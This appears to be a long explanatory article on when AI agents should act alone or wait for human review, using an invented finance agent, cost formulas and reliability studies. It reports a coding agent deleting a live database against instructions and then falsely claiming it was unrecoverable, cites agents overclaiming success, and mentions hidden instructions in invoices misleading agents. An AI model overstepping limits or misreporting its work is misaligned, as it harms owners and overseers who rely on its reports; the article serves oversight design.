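Human review only helps if the reviewer could recognise a mistake. If an action could cause serious, permanent harm and a person can check it in time, the agent should ask first. If a person couldn't tell whether such an action was right, asking for approval wouldn't catch a mistake, and the agent shouldn't perform the action at all.

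### Four levels of autonomy

AWS's three tiers let an agent act alone, act and notify an operator, or wait for approval. A company also needs a fourth tier for actions the agent may never perform. In the invented company, the tiers might work like this:

| Tier | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | the likely loss is small | small refunds, memo lines |
| Act and notify | someone can undo a mistake before it does much harm | payment terms |
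| Ask first | a mistake is costly or hard to undo, and a person can recognise it | bank details |
| Never | the law reserves the decision for a person, or no available check makes the risk acceptable | dismissing an employee, raising the agent's own spending limit |

The tiers apply to actions rather than to the agent as a whole, so the same agent can refund a customer on its own but wait for a clerk before changing an account number. The agent should first meet an acceptance bar even for actions where a single mistake does little harm, because 6,000 small mistakes add up to a large loss.

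An agent can still help with a decision it isn't allowed to make. IMDA describes a system at the Bank of Singapore that reads customers' tax records, company reports and property documents, then drafts a memo on where their wealth came from. It can't start work on its own or decide whether to accept a customer. Bank staff check its work at several points and make the final decision. A company could likewise let an agent collect the receipts for a disciplinary case, as long as a manager judged them.

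Dayos sorts requests into three levels. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, access requests and questions about ticket status. For another 30%, such as correcting the links between two systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and the release of new software to live systems.

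Dayos replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. But this is the company's own success story, and IMDA's account of it doesn't give the agent's error rate at any level.

The lowest level also looks too lenient for some actions. Dayos treats password resets and access requests as fully reversible, and lets the user who made the request confirm the agent's proposal. An impostor would confirm it too. Dayos can withdraw the access later, but the impostor may already have copied the files. A reviewer audits a sample of these requests, but perhaps only after the damage is done. A company copying this scheme should probably put status questions in the lowest level and ask for stronger proof of identity before a reset.

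"Act and notify" works only if staff have enough time to respond. If the agent changes a supplier's payment terms on Monday and the next bill is due on Friday, staff have four days. If the agent sends an instant bank transfer, they may have no time.

The company can sometimes create that time by delaying when an action takes effect. The agent might schedule payments at noon for release at 5 p.m., which gives staff five hours to cancel a wrong one. New bank details could take effect two days after the company notifies the supplier at its old address. The delay inconveniences a few honest suppliers but makes a mistake much cheaper to correct.

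### Why permissions have to enforce the tiers

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people write and run software online. Lemkin reported that he had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database anyway, then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored.

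Lemkin had in effect put deletion in the "ask first" tier. But the agent still had permission to change the live database, so his instruction was the only safeguard. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. An agent working on a development database could then make the same mistake without destroying live data.

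The agent's false claim that the data could not be restored might also have led its owner to give up on a recovery that was available. A company should test in advance, on test data, whether it can reverse an action, since the agent's own account may be wrong.

IMDA advises organisations to prefer fixed limits to instructions. If an agent shouldn't use a tool, the organisation should block its access rather than tell it in a prompt not to use the tool. In a case study on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA notes that agents may "forget" limits set in prompts and that attackers may bypass them. AWS recommends writing the tiers as policies that a gateway checks before the agent can act. Luo and Leon-Garcia also put enforcement outside the agent, so that the limits don't depend on the agent's restraint.

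For changes to suppliers' bank details, the finance agent's tool could be limited to adding proposed account numbers to a waiting list. A clerk, using a separate login that the agent doesn't have, would compare each number with a trusted source and move it into the supplier's record. The clerk's approval would cover only that number for that supplier, so any later edit by the agent would need a new approval.

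Blocking one tool isn't enough if another can achieve the same result. An agent that can't change a supplier's account number might still be able to create a new supplier with the same name and a different account. It might also have general access to the database or be able to open the accounting system in a web browser. The company has to find every way the agent could get the same result and put the same check on each.

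Spending limits have similar gaps. If the agent needs approval for payments above $5,000, it could pay a $12,000 invoice in three instalments of $4,000. A weekly limit on total payments to each supplier would stop this. The company also needs a limit on total refunds, because a fault that issued every $40 refund ten times would never exceed a limit on single refunds. The agent normally refunds about $48,000 each working day, so the fault could pay out $480,000 in a day. A daily cap of $60,000 would stop most of that.

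But the cap wouldn't help if the agent refunded the wrong people in the usual amounts. The company would lose $240,000 over the week while the refund total looked normal. Finding mistakes that look like ordinary work still requires inspection, because permissions only limit the damage from unusual actions.

Under IMDA's guidance, an employee also shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. If a junior clerk may approve payments only up to $1,000, an agent acting for that clerk should have the same limit.

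The company should test all these limits before relying on them. IMDA recommends attempting forbidden actions to see whether the restrictions hold. A tester could tell the finance agent to change an account number without approval, then hide the same instruction in an invoice, and check the supplier's record both times. Oracle advises testers to check the underlying system as well as the agent's reply, since an agent can report an error after creating a duplicate payment.

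### Where the invoices go

Two of the finance agent's three main actions are fairly easy to place. Small refunds can go in the "act alone" tier, within a daily cap, once tests show that the agent is accurate enough. Changes to bank details belong in "ask first". Reviewing all 100 changes takes 50 hours and costs $3,000 a week, which is little compared with the $60,000 the company would lose from one mistake.

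Invoice payments are harder to sort. Reviewing all 4,000 would take 400 hours a week, the work of about ten full-time employees, and cost $24,000. At a 1% error rate, the agent's mistakes would cost $80,000 a week, so checking everything looks worthwhile. At 0.1%, they would cost $8,000, and review would cost three times as much as it could save. The right tier for an invoice therefore depends on how likely it is to be wrong as well as what a mistake would cost.

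## Calculating when review is worth its cost

A company can decide whether to review an action by comparing the average cost of reviewing it with the average cost of letting it through. The comparison needs four numbers: the probability $e$ that the action is wrong, the error cost $C$, the cost $r$ of one review, and the catch rate $d$, which is the share of reviewed wrong actions that the reviewer stops.

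If the agent acts without review, the company loses $C$ with probability $e$, so the expected loss is $eC$. An invoice payment with a 1% chance of error and an error cost of $2,000 has an expected loss of $20. The company will lose $2,000 on about one in 100 such payments, which averages $20 per payment.

Reviewing each action costs $r$, and the reviewer misses a share $1-d$ of the wrong actions, so the expected cost per action is $r + e(1-d)C$, where $e$ is the error rate and $C$ is the cost of a wrong action. Suppose the expected loss without review is $20 per invoice. If a review costs $6 and catches 70% of wrong payments, the expected cost with review is $6 plus 30% of $20, or $12, which saves $8 per invoice.

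In general, review pays when

$$r + e(1-d)C < eC$$

Subtracting $e(1-d)C$ from both sides leaves $r < edC$, and dividing by $dC$ gives

$$e > \frac{r}{dC}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even error probability, the chance of error above which reviewing an action costs less than letting it through. For the invented finance agent, it varies enormously:

| Action | Review cost | Error cost | Break-even, perfect reviewers | Break-even, reviewers who catch 70% |
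|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | $4 | $40 | 10% | 14.3% |
| Invoice payment | $6 | $2,000 | 0.3% | 0.43% |
| Change of bank details | $30 | $60,000 | 0.05% | 0.07% |

With perfect reviewers, reviewing a refund is worth the cost only if the chance of an error is at least 10%, while for a change of bank details the threshold is 0.05%. If an agent gets 1% of each type of task wrong, the business should therefore review the agent's invoices and bank changes but not its refunds.

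If a group of actions all look equally risky, the cheapest policy is to review all of them or none. But the formula includes only the benefit of stopping mistakes, and leaves out the value of what the company learns from review. A random audit of refunds can be worthwhile even when reviewing every refund is not, because the company can use it to check whether the error rate is really below 10%.

### Where the rule comes from

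The rule is older than AI agents. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, some too damaged to read reliably. The machines could reject a character instead of guessing. Chow weighted the consequences of each decision and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost.

Chow also considered fixing the share of characters the machine rejects and minimising the errors among the rest. A company whose reviewers have only 40 hours a week faces the same kind of problem, and should use those hours where each minute prevents the most expected loss. If the error probability is 1% and reviewers are perfect, reviewing a change of bank details prevents $600 of expected loss in 30 minutes, or $20 a minute. Reviewing an invoice prevents $20 in six minutes, or about $3.30 a minute.

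Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. Suppose the company lowers its review threshold from a 2% error probability to 1%, which sends another 200 invoices to a person. If the probabilities are accurate, the company can estimate before anyone checks those invoices that between two and four of them are wrong.

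Later work usually states the rule in terms of confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that an agent with accurate confidence should act only if that confidence is at least $1 - r/C$. This is the break-even formula with perfect reviewers, since confidence is $1 - e$. For invoices, the agent would need 99.7% confidence to act alone.

The company only needs to know which side of the threshold each probability is on, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which rejecting a case costs 20% as much as an error. In that example, the machine should act when its confidence is above 80%, whether that is 88% or 96%. The cost of review can also vary between cases, as it does in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). An invoice in an unfamiliar language might take $15 of staff time to check, which would raise its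 break-even probability from 0.3% to 0.75%.

Review is never worthwhile if it costs more than the mistake it would prevent. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, notes that always making a prediction is cheaper in that case. If a wrong memo line costs $1 to correct, checking it first for $4 costs more than it could save.

### Why worse reviewers justify less review

A lower catch rate raises the break-even probability, so a company with less accurate reviewers should send them fewer items. Suppose each invoice has a 0.4% chance of being wrong, for an expected loss of $8 without review. A review that costs $6 and catches every mistake saves a net $2 per invoice. If the same review catches only 70% of mistakes, the missed ones add an expected $2.40, bringing the total to $8.40, which is more than the $8 expected loss without review.

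A company shouldn't pay for reviews that stop too few mistakes, so the formula's result is correct for the two options it compares. But skipping review doesn't make the mistakes more acceptable, and they would cost $32,000 a week across 4,000 invoices. A company with poor reviewers should look for other options.

Take changes of bank details, with a 1% chance of error. Suppose a reviewer could phone each supplier at a number already on file, or a clerk could make the changes without the agent. With invented costs, the options compare as follows:

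| Option | Cost of the work or check | Expected loss from mistakes | Total per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts alone | $0 | $600 | $600 |
| A reviewer reads the change and catches 70% of errors | $30 | $180 | $210 |
| A clerk makes the change and errs 0.1% of the time | $50 | $60 | $110 |
| A reviewer phones the supplier and catches 95% of errors | $45 | $30 | $75 |

The phone call costs 50% more than reading the change, but it prevents another $150 of expected loss. If nobody could phone the suppliers, the company should withdraw the agent's permission and let the clerk make the changes. Weak review would be the cheapest of the three remaining options only if the agent's error probability were between about 0.07% and 0.44%.

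Doctors face a similar choice when deciding whether to test a patient. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one probability of disease above which a test is worth doing and a higher one above which the doctor should treat without testing. Between the two, the test result might change the decision.

Another remedy is a cheaper check. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, divided the review of a research paper into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. Human judgements on three well-chosen aspects, combined with AI assessments of all ten, predicted a paper's overall score almost as well as human judgements on every aspect. This was a simulation in which software extracted the human judgements from existing reviews, and live reviewers might do worse. A company could try something similar with invoices. If clerks checked only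 the payee and the amount, for $2 an invoice, the break-even probability would be 0.14% even with a catch rate of 70%.

### Delay and wrongly blocked actions

Review also holds up correct actions, and reviewers sometimes block them. Let $w$ be the average cost of the delay, $f$ the share of correct actions that reviewers block, and $B$ the cost of wrongly blocking one. Review then pays when

$$e > \frac{r + w + fB}{dC + fB}$$

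Suppose each invoice loses an average of $2 in early-payment discounts while it waits, and reviewers mistakenly block 1% of correct invoices, costing $100 each time. With a catch rate of 70%, the break-even probability of error rises from 0.43% to 0.64%. For a payment that releases an urgent shipment, a day's delay might cost $500. Review would then be worth its cost only if the probability of error exceeded about 36%, so the company would do better to have a reviewer available at short notice.

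If the review and the delay cost nothing, the formula becomes $fB/(dC + fB)$. Medical Algorithms' *testing and test treatment thresholds* gives a formula of the same form for a medical test that carries no risk, with the harm of treating a healthy person in place of $B$ and the benefit of treating an ill one in place of $C$. A less sensitive test raises the threshold, just as a lower catch rate does.

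*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) includes the cost of wrong refusals in an example about card payments. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a genuine payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is above about 15%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above about 4%, which can mean refusing a large payment that is 95% likely to be genuine.

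### Turning the rule into a money limit

The same formula can show how large a possible loss has to be before review pays:

$$C > \frac{r}{de}$$

If a payment has a 0.2% chance of being wrong and a perfect review costs $6, review pays once a mistake would cost more than $3,000. The limit falls quickly as the risk rises:

| Chance that the payment is wrong | Limit, perfect reviewers | Limit, reviewers who catch 70% |
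|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $12,000 | $17,143 |
| 0.2% | $3,000 | $4,286 |
| 1% | $600 | $857 |
| 5% | $120 | $171 |

These limits apply to the loss, not the invoice amount. If the company usually recovers 80% of misdirected money, a $3,000 loss corresponds to a $15,000 invoice. It could send invoices above $15,000 to a clerk and let the agent pay the rest. The limit could be lower for new suppliers if their invoices are wrong more often.

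A money limit is easy to explain and doesn't depend on the agent's confidence in each payment. But the error rate used to set the limit should come from payments near it. Large invoices may have more unusual terms and attract more fraud, so an error rate measured mostly on $300 invoices could make the limit too high.

### Testing the usual confidence thresholds

Vendors often recommend simpler rules. *How to Build Human-in-the-Loop Oversight for Production AI Agents* (Wells, 2025), a guide from the AI monitoring company Galileo, suggests sending decisions to a person when confidence falls below a threshold of 80% to 90%. Its thresholds for specific fields are 80% to 85% for routine customer service, 90% to 95% for financial services and at least 95% for health care.

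With perfect reviewers, a 90% threshold is right only if a mistake costs ten times as much as a review. That is true of the finance agent's refunds, but a wrong invoice payment costs 333 times as much as a review, and a wrong change of bank details costs 2,000 times as much. At 90% confidence, skipping review of an invoice payment saves $6 but has an expected loss of $200. Even at 95%, the expected loss is $100.

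Most payments above the threshold will be safer than this, so the loss depends on how many are close to it. Suppose 200 invoices a week have confidence scores between 90% and 99.7%, and 3% of them are wrong. Those six mistakes would cost $12,000, while reviewing all 200 invoices would cost $1,200.

Wells also recommends escalating 10% to 15% of decisions, to keep the workload sustainable. This may be a sensible staffing target, but it gives little guidance on which decisions need review. If the finance company reviewed every change of bank details, a tenth of invoices and no refunds, it would review only 5% of all actions. It could reach 10% by reviewing 1,010 refunds and nothing else.

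Software defaults have the same weakness. Many programs that sort cases into two groups use a default cut-off of 50%. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, calls this cut-off "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

Raising the invoice threshold to 99.7% works only if the agent's confidence is accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in confidence raises the expected cost, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. If the agent is overconfident by one percentage point, it will let through payments with up to a 1.3% chance of error, or $26 of expected loss. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single threshold is not the best rule when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for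 each class of case. A company could similarly set different thresholds for familiar and new suppliers, based on how often payments to each group turn out to be wrong.

The probabilities also have to reflect the company's normal mix of cases. Suppose a developer trains a program to spot wrong invoices, using a sample in which half are wrong, but only 1% are wrong in normal work. If the program gives an invoice a 23% chance of being wrong, Elkan's correction for this difference lowers the chance to about 0.3%. Using the uncorrected probabilities would send far too many invoices to review.

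### Counting each loss once

Review can also be so expensive that the right confidence threshold is well below 80%. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studied AI systems that moderate online content and estimated that a human review cost about 64% as much as a mistake. If reviewers made no mistakes and the confidence scores were accurate, review would be worth its cost only when confidence was below 36%.

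In one test, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini made about 900 moderation decisions and got 150 wrong. Accepting them all without review cost $127. One review trigger used the probability the model assigned to its answer, and it sent 339 decisions to people at a reported cost of $138. Bachar and colleagues trained a program to predict the model's mistakes, which sent 148 decisions to people at a reported cost of $38.

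The ranking is believable, but the $38 is too low. If 150 mistakes cost $127, each costs about $0.85 and each review about $0.54, so 148 reviews alone would cost $80. The formula that Bachar and colleagues use adds the cost of every mistake the trigger misses and also subtracts the avoided loss for every mistake it catches, which counts the benefit of catching a mistake twice. If that benefit is counted once, the published figures give a total of about $120 for the trained program and more than $200 for the simpler trigger. Review was therefore only slightly better than no review when the trained program triggered it, and much worse when the simpler trigger did.

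Elkan described this kind of accounting error 25 years earlier, in a widely used set of loan data. Its cost table treated refusing a bad borrower as free and refusing a good one as a loss, although either refusal leaves the bank with the same cash. He recommends measuring every outcome from the bank's position before the decision. If the finance company counted a missed mistake as a $2,000 loss and a caught one as a $2,000 gain, it would halve the break-even probability for invoices to 0.15% and pay for too much review.

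### Losses that averages handle badly

A company can survive many small losses but perhaps not a single loss equal to their total. Suppose one payment in a million would cause a $5 million loss and bankrupt the company. The expected loss is $5 per payment, so a $6 review costs more than it saves on average. But the agent makes 208,000 payments a year, so without review the company has about a 19% chance of going bankrupt within the year.

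The company could assign bankruptcy a higher cost, but it would still have to estimate a one-in-a-million probability, which no realistic test could do. A cap on total exposure doesn't require that estimate. For example, the bank could refuse any payment that was above $250,000, or that took the day's total above a set amount, unless two people released the money. The company would set both limits at amounts it could afford to lose.

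An average error rate can be misleading when one fault causes many errors. If an agent misreads the returns policy and gets every refund wrong in one week out of 100, its average error rate is 1%, well below the 10% break-even. But in that week every $4 review would prevent a $40 loss, and the first review could reveal the fault in time to avoid the remaining errors.

The company could release refunds in batches, checking 20 of each day's 1,200 before releasing the rest. The checks would cost $400 a week, compared with an average loss of $2,400. Even if a fault affected only a fifth of the refunds, a random sample of 20 would have about a 99% chance of including a wrong one. The checks would delay refunds slightly, and they would work only if the reviewer could recognise the fault.

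The hardest objection is that the company saves $6 by skipping a review, while a supplier who never agreed to the risk may bear the loss. Including the supplier's loss in the error cost helps, and as Elkan notes, costs don't have to be monetary. But the cheapest policy overall can still concentrate mistakes on a few people. If the agent gets 0.25% of foreign suppliers' invoices wrong and 0.05% of domestic ones, neither rate reaches the 0.3% break-even for review, yet foreign suppliers suffer five times as many mistakes per invoice.

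Clerks' mistakes already harm suppliers without their permission, but that justifies only as much risk from the agent as suppliers faced before. The company should therefore require that no group suffer more errors under the agent than it did under the clerks, even where the total cost would be lower. For a decision such as dismissing an employee, a low error rate doesn't by itself justify leaving the decision to the agent, because people may reasonably expect another person to be responsible for it.

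Such cases need fixed rules that no confidence score can override. Wells recommends flat thresholds but says that transactions above a financial limit should require approval regardless of confidence. This is sensible because confidence scores can be wrong in the most dangerous cases. For example, a hidden instruction in an invoice could make an agent highly confident in a fraudster's account number.

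The company can calculate what fixed rules cost. If the chance of a wrong change of bank details fell to 0.01%, each $30 review would prevent only $6 of expected loss, and reviewing all 100 changes would cost $2,400 a week more than it saved. That may be a reasonable price for protection against fraud that the estimate doesn't account for. Reviewing all 6,000 refunds would cost $24,000 a week, which would be much harder to justify when a daily cap already limits the loss.

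## Testing whether the agent is accurate enough to act alone

The finance company can use the break-even probabilities for perfect reviewers as its acceptance thresholds. It then has to measure how often the agent is wrong on the company's own work.

### Deciding what counts as wrong, and who judges

Before the test starts, the company should write down what makes each kind of action wrong and how it will settle doubtful cases:

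| Action | Wrong if | Who judges, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Small refund | the customer wasn't owed it, the amount is wrong, or the company has already paid it | a clerk checks the order and the returns policy |
| Invoice payment | the payee, account or amount is wrong, or the invoice is a duplicate | an accountant checks the contract, purchase order and delivery record |
| Change of bank details | the supplier didn't ask for it, or any digit is wrong | a clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file |

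Writing down what counts as a mistake before the test stops people from excusing mistakes once they have seen them. For example, a payment that goes out a day late is probably wrong only if the company loses a discount, but the company should decide that before it knows how many payments were late.

The company should also report the cases the agent declines separately, as with IDx-DR's missing results.

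*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) reports that manual evaluation is the most common method among teams building agents, and that teams with deployed agents often combine it with automated checks. This combination suits invoices because software can compare two account numbers exactly, while a person is better at judging whether a customer was owed a refund.

An agent's own report is poor evidence of its accuracy. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) compared five agents' closing messages on 97 professional tasks with the work they had done. Each agent falsely claimed success on at least 17 tasks, and one did so on 55, although about half of those were milder overclaims.

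### Running the agent in shadow

In shadow running, which is also used for hospital software, the agent proposes actions on real cases while people do the work. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends blocking everything the agent tries to write to outside systems and auditing the record of its steps. The company can save the difficult cases for later tests.

Clerks shouldn't see the agent's proposal before they decide, because they might copy it. If the agent proposes paying an invoice to one account and a clerk pays it to another, an accountant checks the contract to see which account is right.

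*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), which discusses agents in small and medium-sized companies, calls shadow running the most important discipline in a first project. Shadow running can reveal missing data, unreliable connections between systems and corrections that employees make without recording them. For instance, a clerk may know that one supplier always puts an old address on its invoices, but the agent has not been given that information.

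But an agent running in shadow never has to respond to the results of its own actions. A shadow run can't show whether the agent would pay twice after losing a payment confirmation, so the company also needs to test it on a copy of the payment system with no real money. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts tests on stored cases and simulations before shadow running, and a limited live trial after it. Full release follows only after the developers have tested monitoring and the return to the old system.

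### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in $n$ cases. If its true error rate is $e$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is the rule of three. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) gives the example of a proofreader who finds no typos in 20 pages and can conclude only that fewer than 15% of pages have one. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who claimed that their operations had no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can't rule out a death rate just under 3%.

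For the finance agent, the rule gives these minimum tests:

| Action | Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small refund | 10% | 30 | under an hour |
| Invoice payment | 0.3% | 1,000 | just over a day |
| Change of bank details | 0.05% | 6,000 | 60 weeks |

Changes of bank details should stay under full review. The agent would fail the test if it made a single mistake in those 60 weeks, and the vendor would probably update it before the end, which would require retesting. Running the agent on old requests would get the company 6,000 cases sooner. This would be useful, but it would reveal little about how the agent handles new kinds of fraud, which are much of the reason for reviewing these changes.

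The refund test, by contrast, is too short. Thirty refunds from one morning might all involve the same returned product. A good agent could also fail by bad luck. One that gets 1% of refunds wrong, a tenth of the 10% limit, has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 30. The company would do better to judge 200 refunds spread over a month and accept up to 12 errors. Passing would still rule out a 10% error rate with 95% confidence, and a 1% agent would almost never fail.

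The rule of three also assumes that the cases are independent. If 1,000 payments go to only 100 suppliers, and the agent's mistakes depend mostly on how each supplier lays out its invoices, the test is closer to having 100 independent cases than 1,000. The upper limit on the error rate would then be about 3%, ten times the bar.

### When a good agent fails the test

Suppose the agent's true error rate for payments is 0.2%, which is below the 0.3% threshold. Its chance of getting 1,000 payments in a row right is $0.998^{1000}$, or about 13.5%, so the test would reject this agent about 86.5% of the time.

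The company has to fix the number of cases, and the number of errors it will accept, before the test starts. If it instead restarts the count after each mistake and waits for a clean run, an agent with an error rate of exactly 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt and a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Most attempts would end early, so all 20 would take only about 6,300 payments, or less than two weeks' work.

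A fair test would need about 18,600 payments, according to the sample-size formula from the IDx-DR trial. This figure assumes an error limit of 0.3%, an expected error rate of 0.2%, a one-sided test at the 5% level and 85% power. The agent would pass with 43 or fewer errors, and an agent with a true error rate of 0.2% would make about 37 on average. Collecting the payments would take nearly five weeks, and judging them all at $6 each would cost about $112,000.

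The test would pay for itself in about 14 weeks if the agent's error rate is 0.2%. At that rate, mistakes cost the company $16,000 a week, compared with $24,000 for reviewing every payment, so letting the agent act alone saves $8,000 a week. Near the break-even point, neither wrongly trusting an agent nor reviewing it unnecessarily would be disastrous. For example, trusting an agent with a 0.4% error rate would cost about $8,000 a week more than review.

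Trusting an agent with a 1% error rate would cost $56,000 a week more than human review. If the company checks 630 of the agent's payments and finds no more than two errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. An agent with a 0.2% error rate has about an 87% chance of passing this test. The error rate of an agent that passes might still be 0.5%, so passing justifies giving it a little more freedom while collecting more evidence, but not letting it pay every invoice.

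### Mistakes in the answer key

At such low error rates, the people judging the agent can make more mistakes than it does. Suppose the company treats its clerks' decisions as correct, but the clerks get 0.5% of payments wrong. In a week of 4,000 payments, an agent with a 0.2% error rate makes 8 mistakes and the clerks make 20. If the mistakes don't overlap, the agent disagrees with the clerks 28 times and appears to have an error rate of 0.7%. Even a perfect agent would have less than a 1% chance of matching the clerks on 1,000 payments in a row.

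An accountant could settle the 28 disagreements in a few hours and remove most of this distortion. The accountant should also check a random sample of the payments the agent and the clerk agreed on, as in the FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests.

Judges who overlook mistakes make the agent look more accurate than it is. If they notice only 70% of its errors, finding none in 1,000 payments rules out error rates above 0.43%, rather than above 0.3%.

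Published benchmarks have the same weakness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 tasks in τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A wrong answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident. On the remaining 26 tasks, the agents were more accurate and their stated confidence matched their results better.

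### Why small errors add up, and when they don't

If a task takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes the whole task correctly 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$). To complete the whole task correctly 99% of the time, the agent would need to be 99.95% accurate at each step.

This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and every mistake is final. If the agent or another program corrects 80% of mistakes before they matter, the effective error rate falls to 0.2% per step and the agent completes 96% of tasks correctly. For example, an agent that misreads an invoice total might correct itself when the purchase order shows a different amount, but recovery is much harder once the company has sent the money.

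In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced the errors in 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. The first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the agents had evidence that something was wrong before the run failed, but they rarely acted on it. In 31%, an agent or a check flagged a problem, but the error remained.

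Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their sample excluded runs in which an agent noticed a mistake and corrected it, and the study can't give a recovery rate. An AI model also did the annotation, which is another reason for caution. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that an agent will use contrary evidence just because it has it. A separate check that blocks payment when the invoice and purchase order differ would be more dependable than relying on the agent to notice.

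For the acceptance test, the company should judge whole payments rather than individual steps, because the final result reflects any recovery from earlier errors. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining separate limits can exaggerate the risk. If 1,000 payments have ten steps each and every step is correct, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on the error rate for each step. Adding the ten limits suggests that up to 3% of payments could be wrong, but applying the rule to the 1,000 whole payments gives a limit of 0.3%.

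### What repeated tests of agents have found

Most published scores come from running an agent once on each task. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in τ-bench and GAIA. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files. The models were released over 24 months and ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used twelve metrics to measure consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of mistakes. Accuracy rose considerably over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

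The consistency score for a task is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds on all five of five attempts scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. Agents that could solve a task often solved it on only some of their attempts.

An inaccurate agent can still score high for consistency. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's results, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time and scores 0.80 for consistency of outcome, while another succeeds 66.5% of the time and scores 0.69. The first is more predictable mainly because it fails so often.

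To measure robustness, the researchers made tools fail at random, changed the format of data and reworded instructions. Most models handled broken tools and new formats well, but some did noticeably worse with reworded instructions, which matters to a company whose customers phrase their refund requests differently. Newer models were better at estimating their overall accuracy, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

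The most capable recent models broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and most violations were not severe. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations for every model, which is a concern for using agents in finance. An older AI model judged the violations, so the exact rates are uncertain. Rabanser and colleagues left severity out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

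Newer models are better but still inconsistent. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing refunds and updating insurance claims, and gave each model 20 attempts at each task. They graded the final state of the company's records, including any changes the agent should not have made:

| Model | Average success on one attempt | Tasks solved on all 20 attempts |
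|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Opus 5 succeeded 20 times in a row on nearly half the tasks. That would almost never happen if it had a 66.5% chance of success on every task, so its failures were concentrated in the rest. A company can use such an agent if it can tell in advance which tasks the agent will complete reliably. Kimi K3 was only nine points less accurate on average, but a company could rely on it for far fewer tasks.

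Many failed attempts ended normally after the agent had made valid changes to the records. Checking for error messages would have missed them.

Sediqin and colleagues found similar instability in even newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They looked at 180 recorded successes on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing computer commands. In 68 of the 180 cases, the agent didn't get the same result on all five runs.

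The best evidence for consistency comes from *cua-speedrun* (2026), in which GPT-6 Astra carried out the same 50 desktop tasks five times. Its average score per run stayed between 87.6% and 91.6%. But results on individual tasks can change even when the average doesn't. In *ComponentBench* (2026), the smaller model GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% in both of two runs, yet 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome the second time.

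Repeating a test doesn't expose every weakness. In one task category of *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents failed every task at least once in three attempts, and the failures tended to recur. Retrying would do little to fix such mistakes.

### Why a benchmark score doesn't transfer

Even a perfect benchmark score would usually not be enough evidence for the finance company to let an agent act alone. If the agent made no mistakes on the 26 usable τ-bench tasks, the upper limit on its error rate would still be about 11%, which is too high even for refunds. If it made no mistakes on the 507 business tasks, the limit would be 0.6%, twice the maximum allowed for payments.

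Running the same tasks more often doesn't solve this. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate two sources of uncertainty in an average score. With $M$ tasks and $N$ attempts at each, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{\tau^2 + \overline{\rho(1-\rho)}/N}{M}$$

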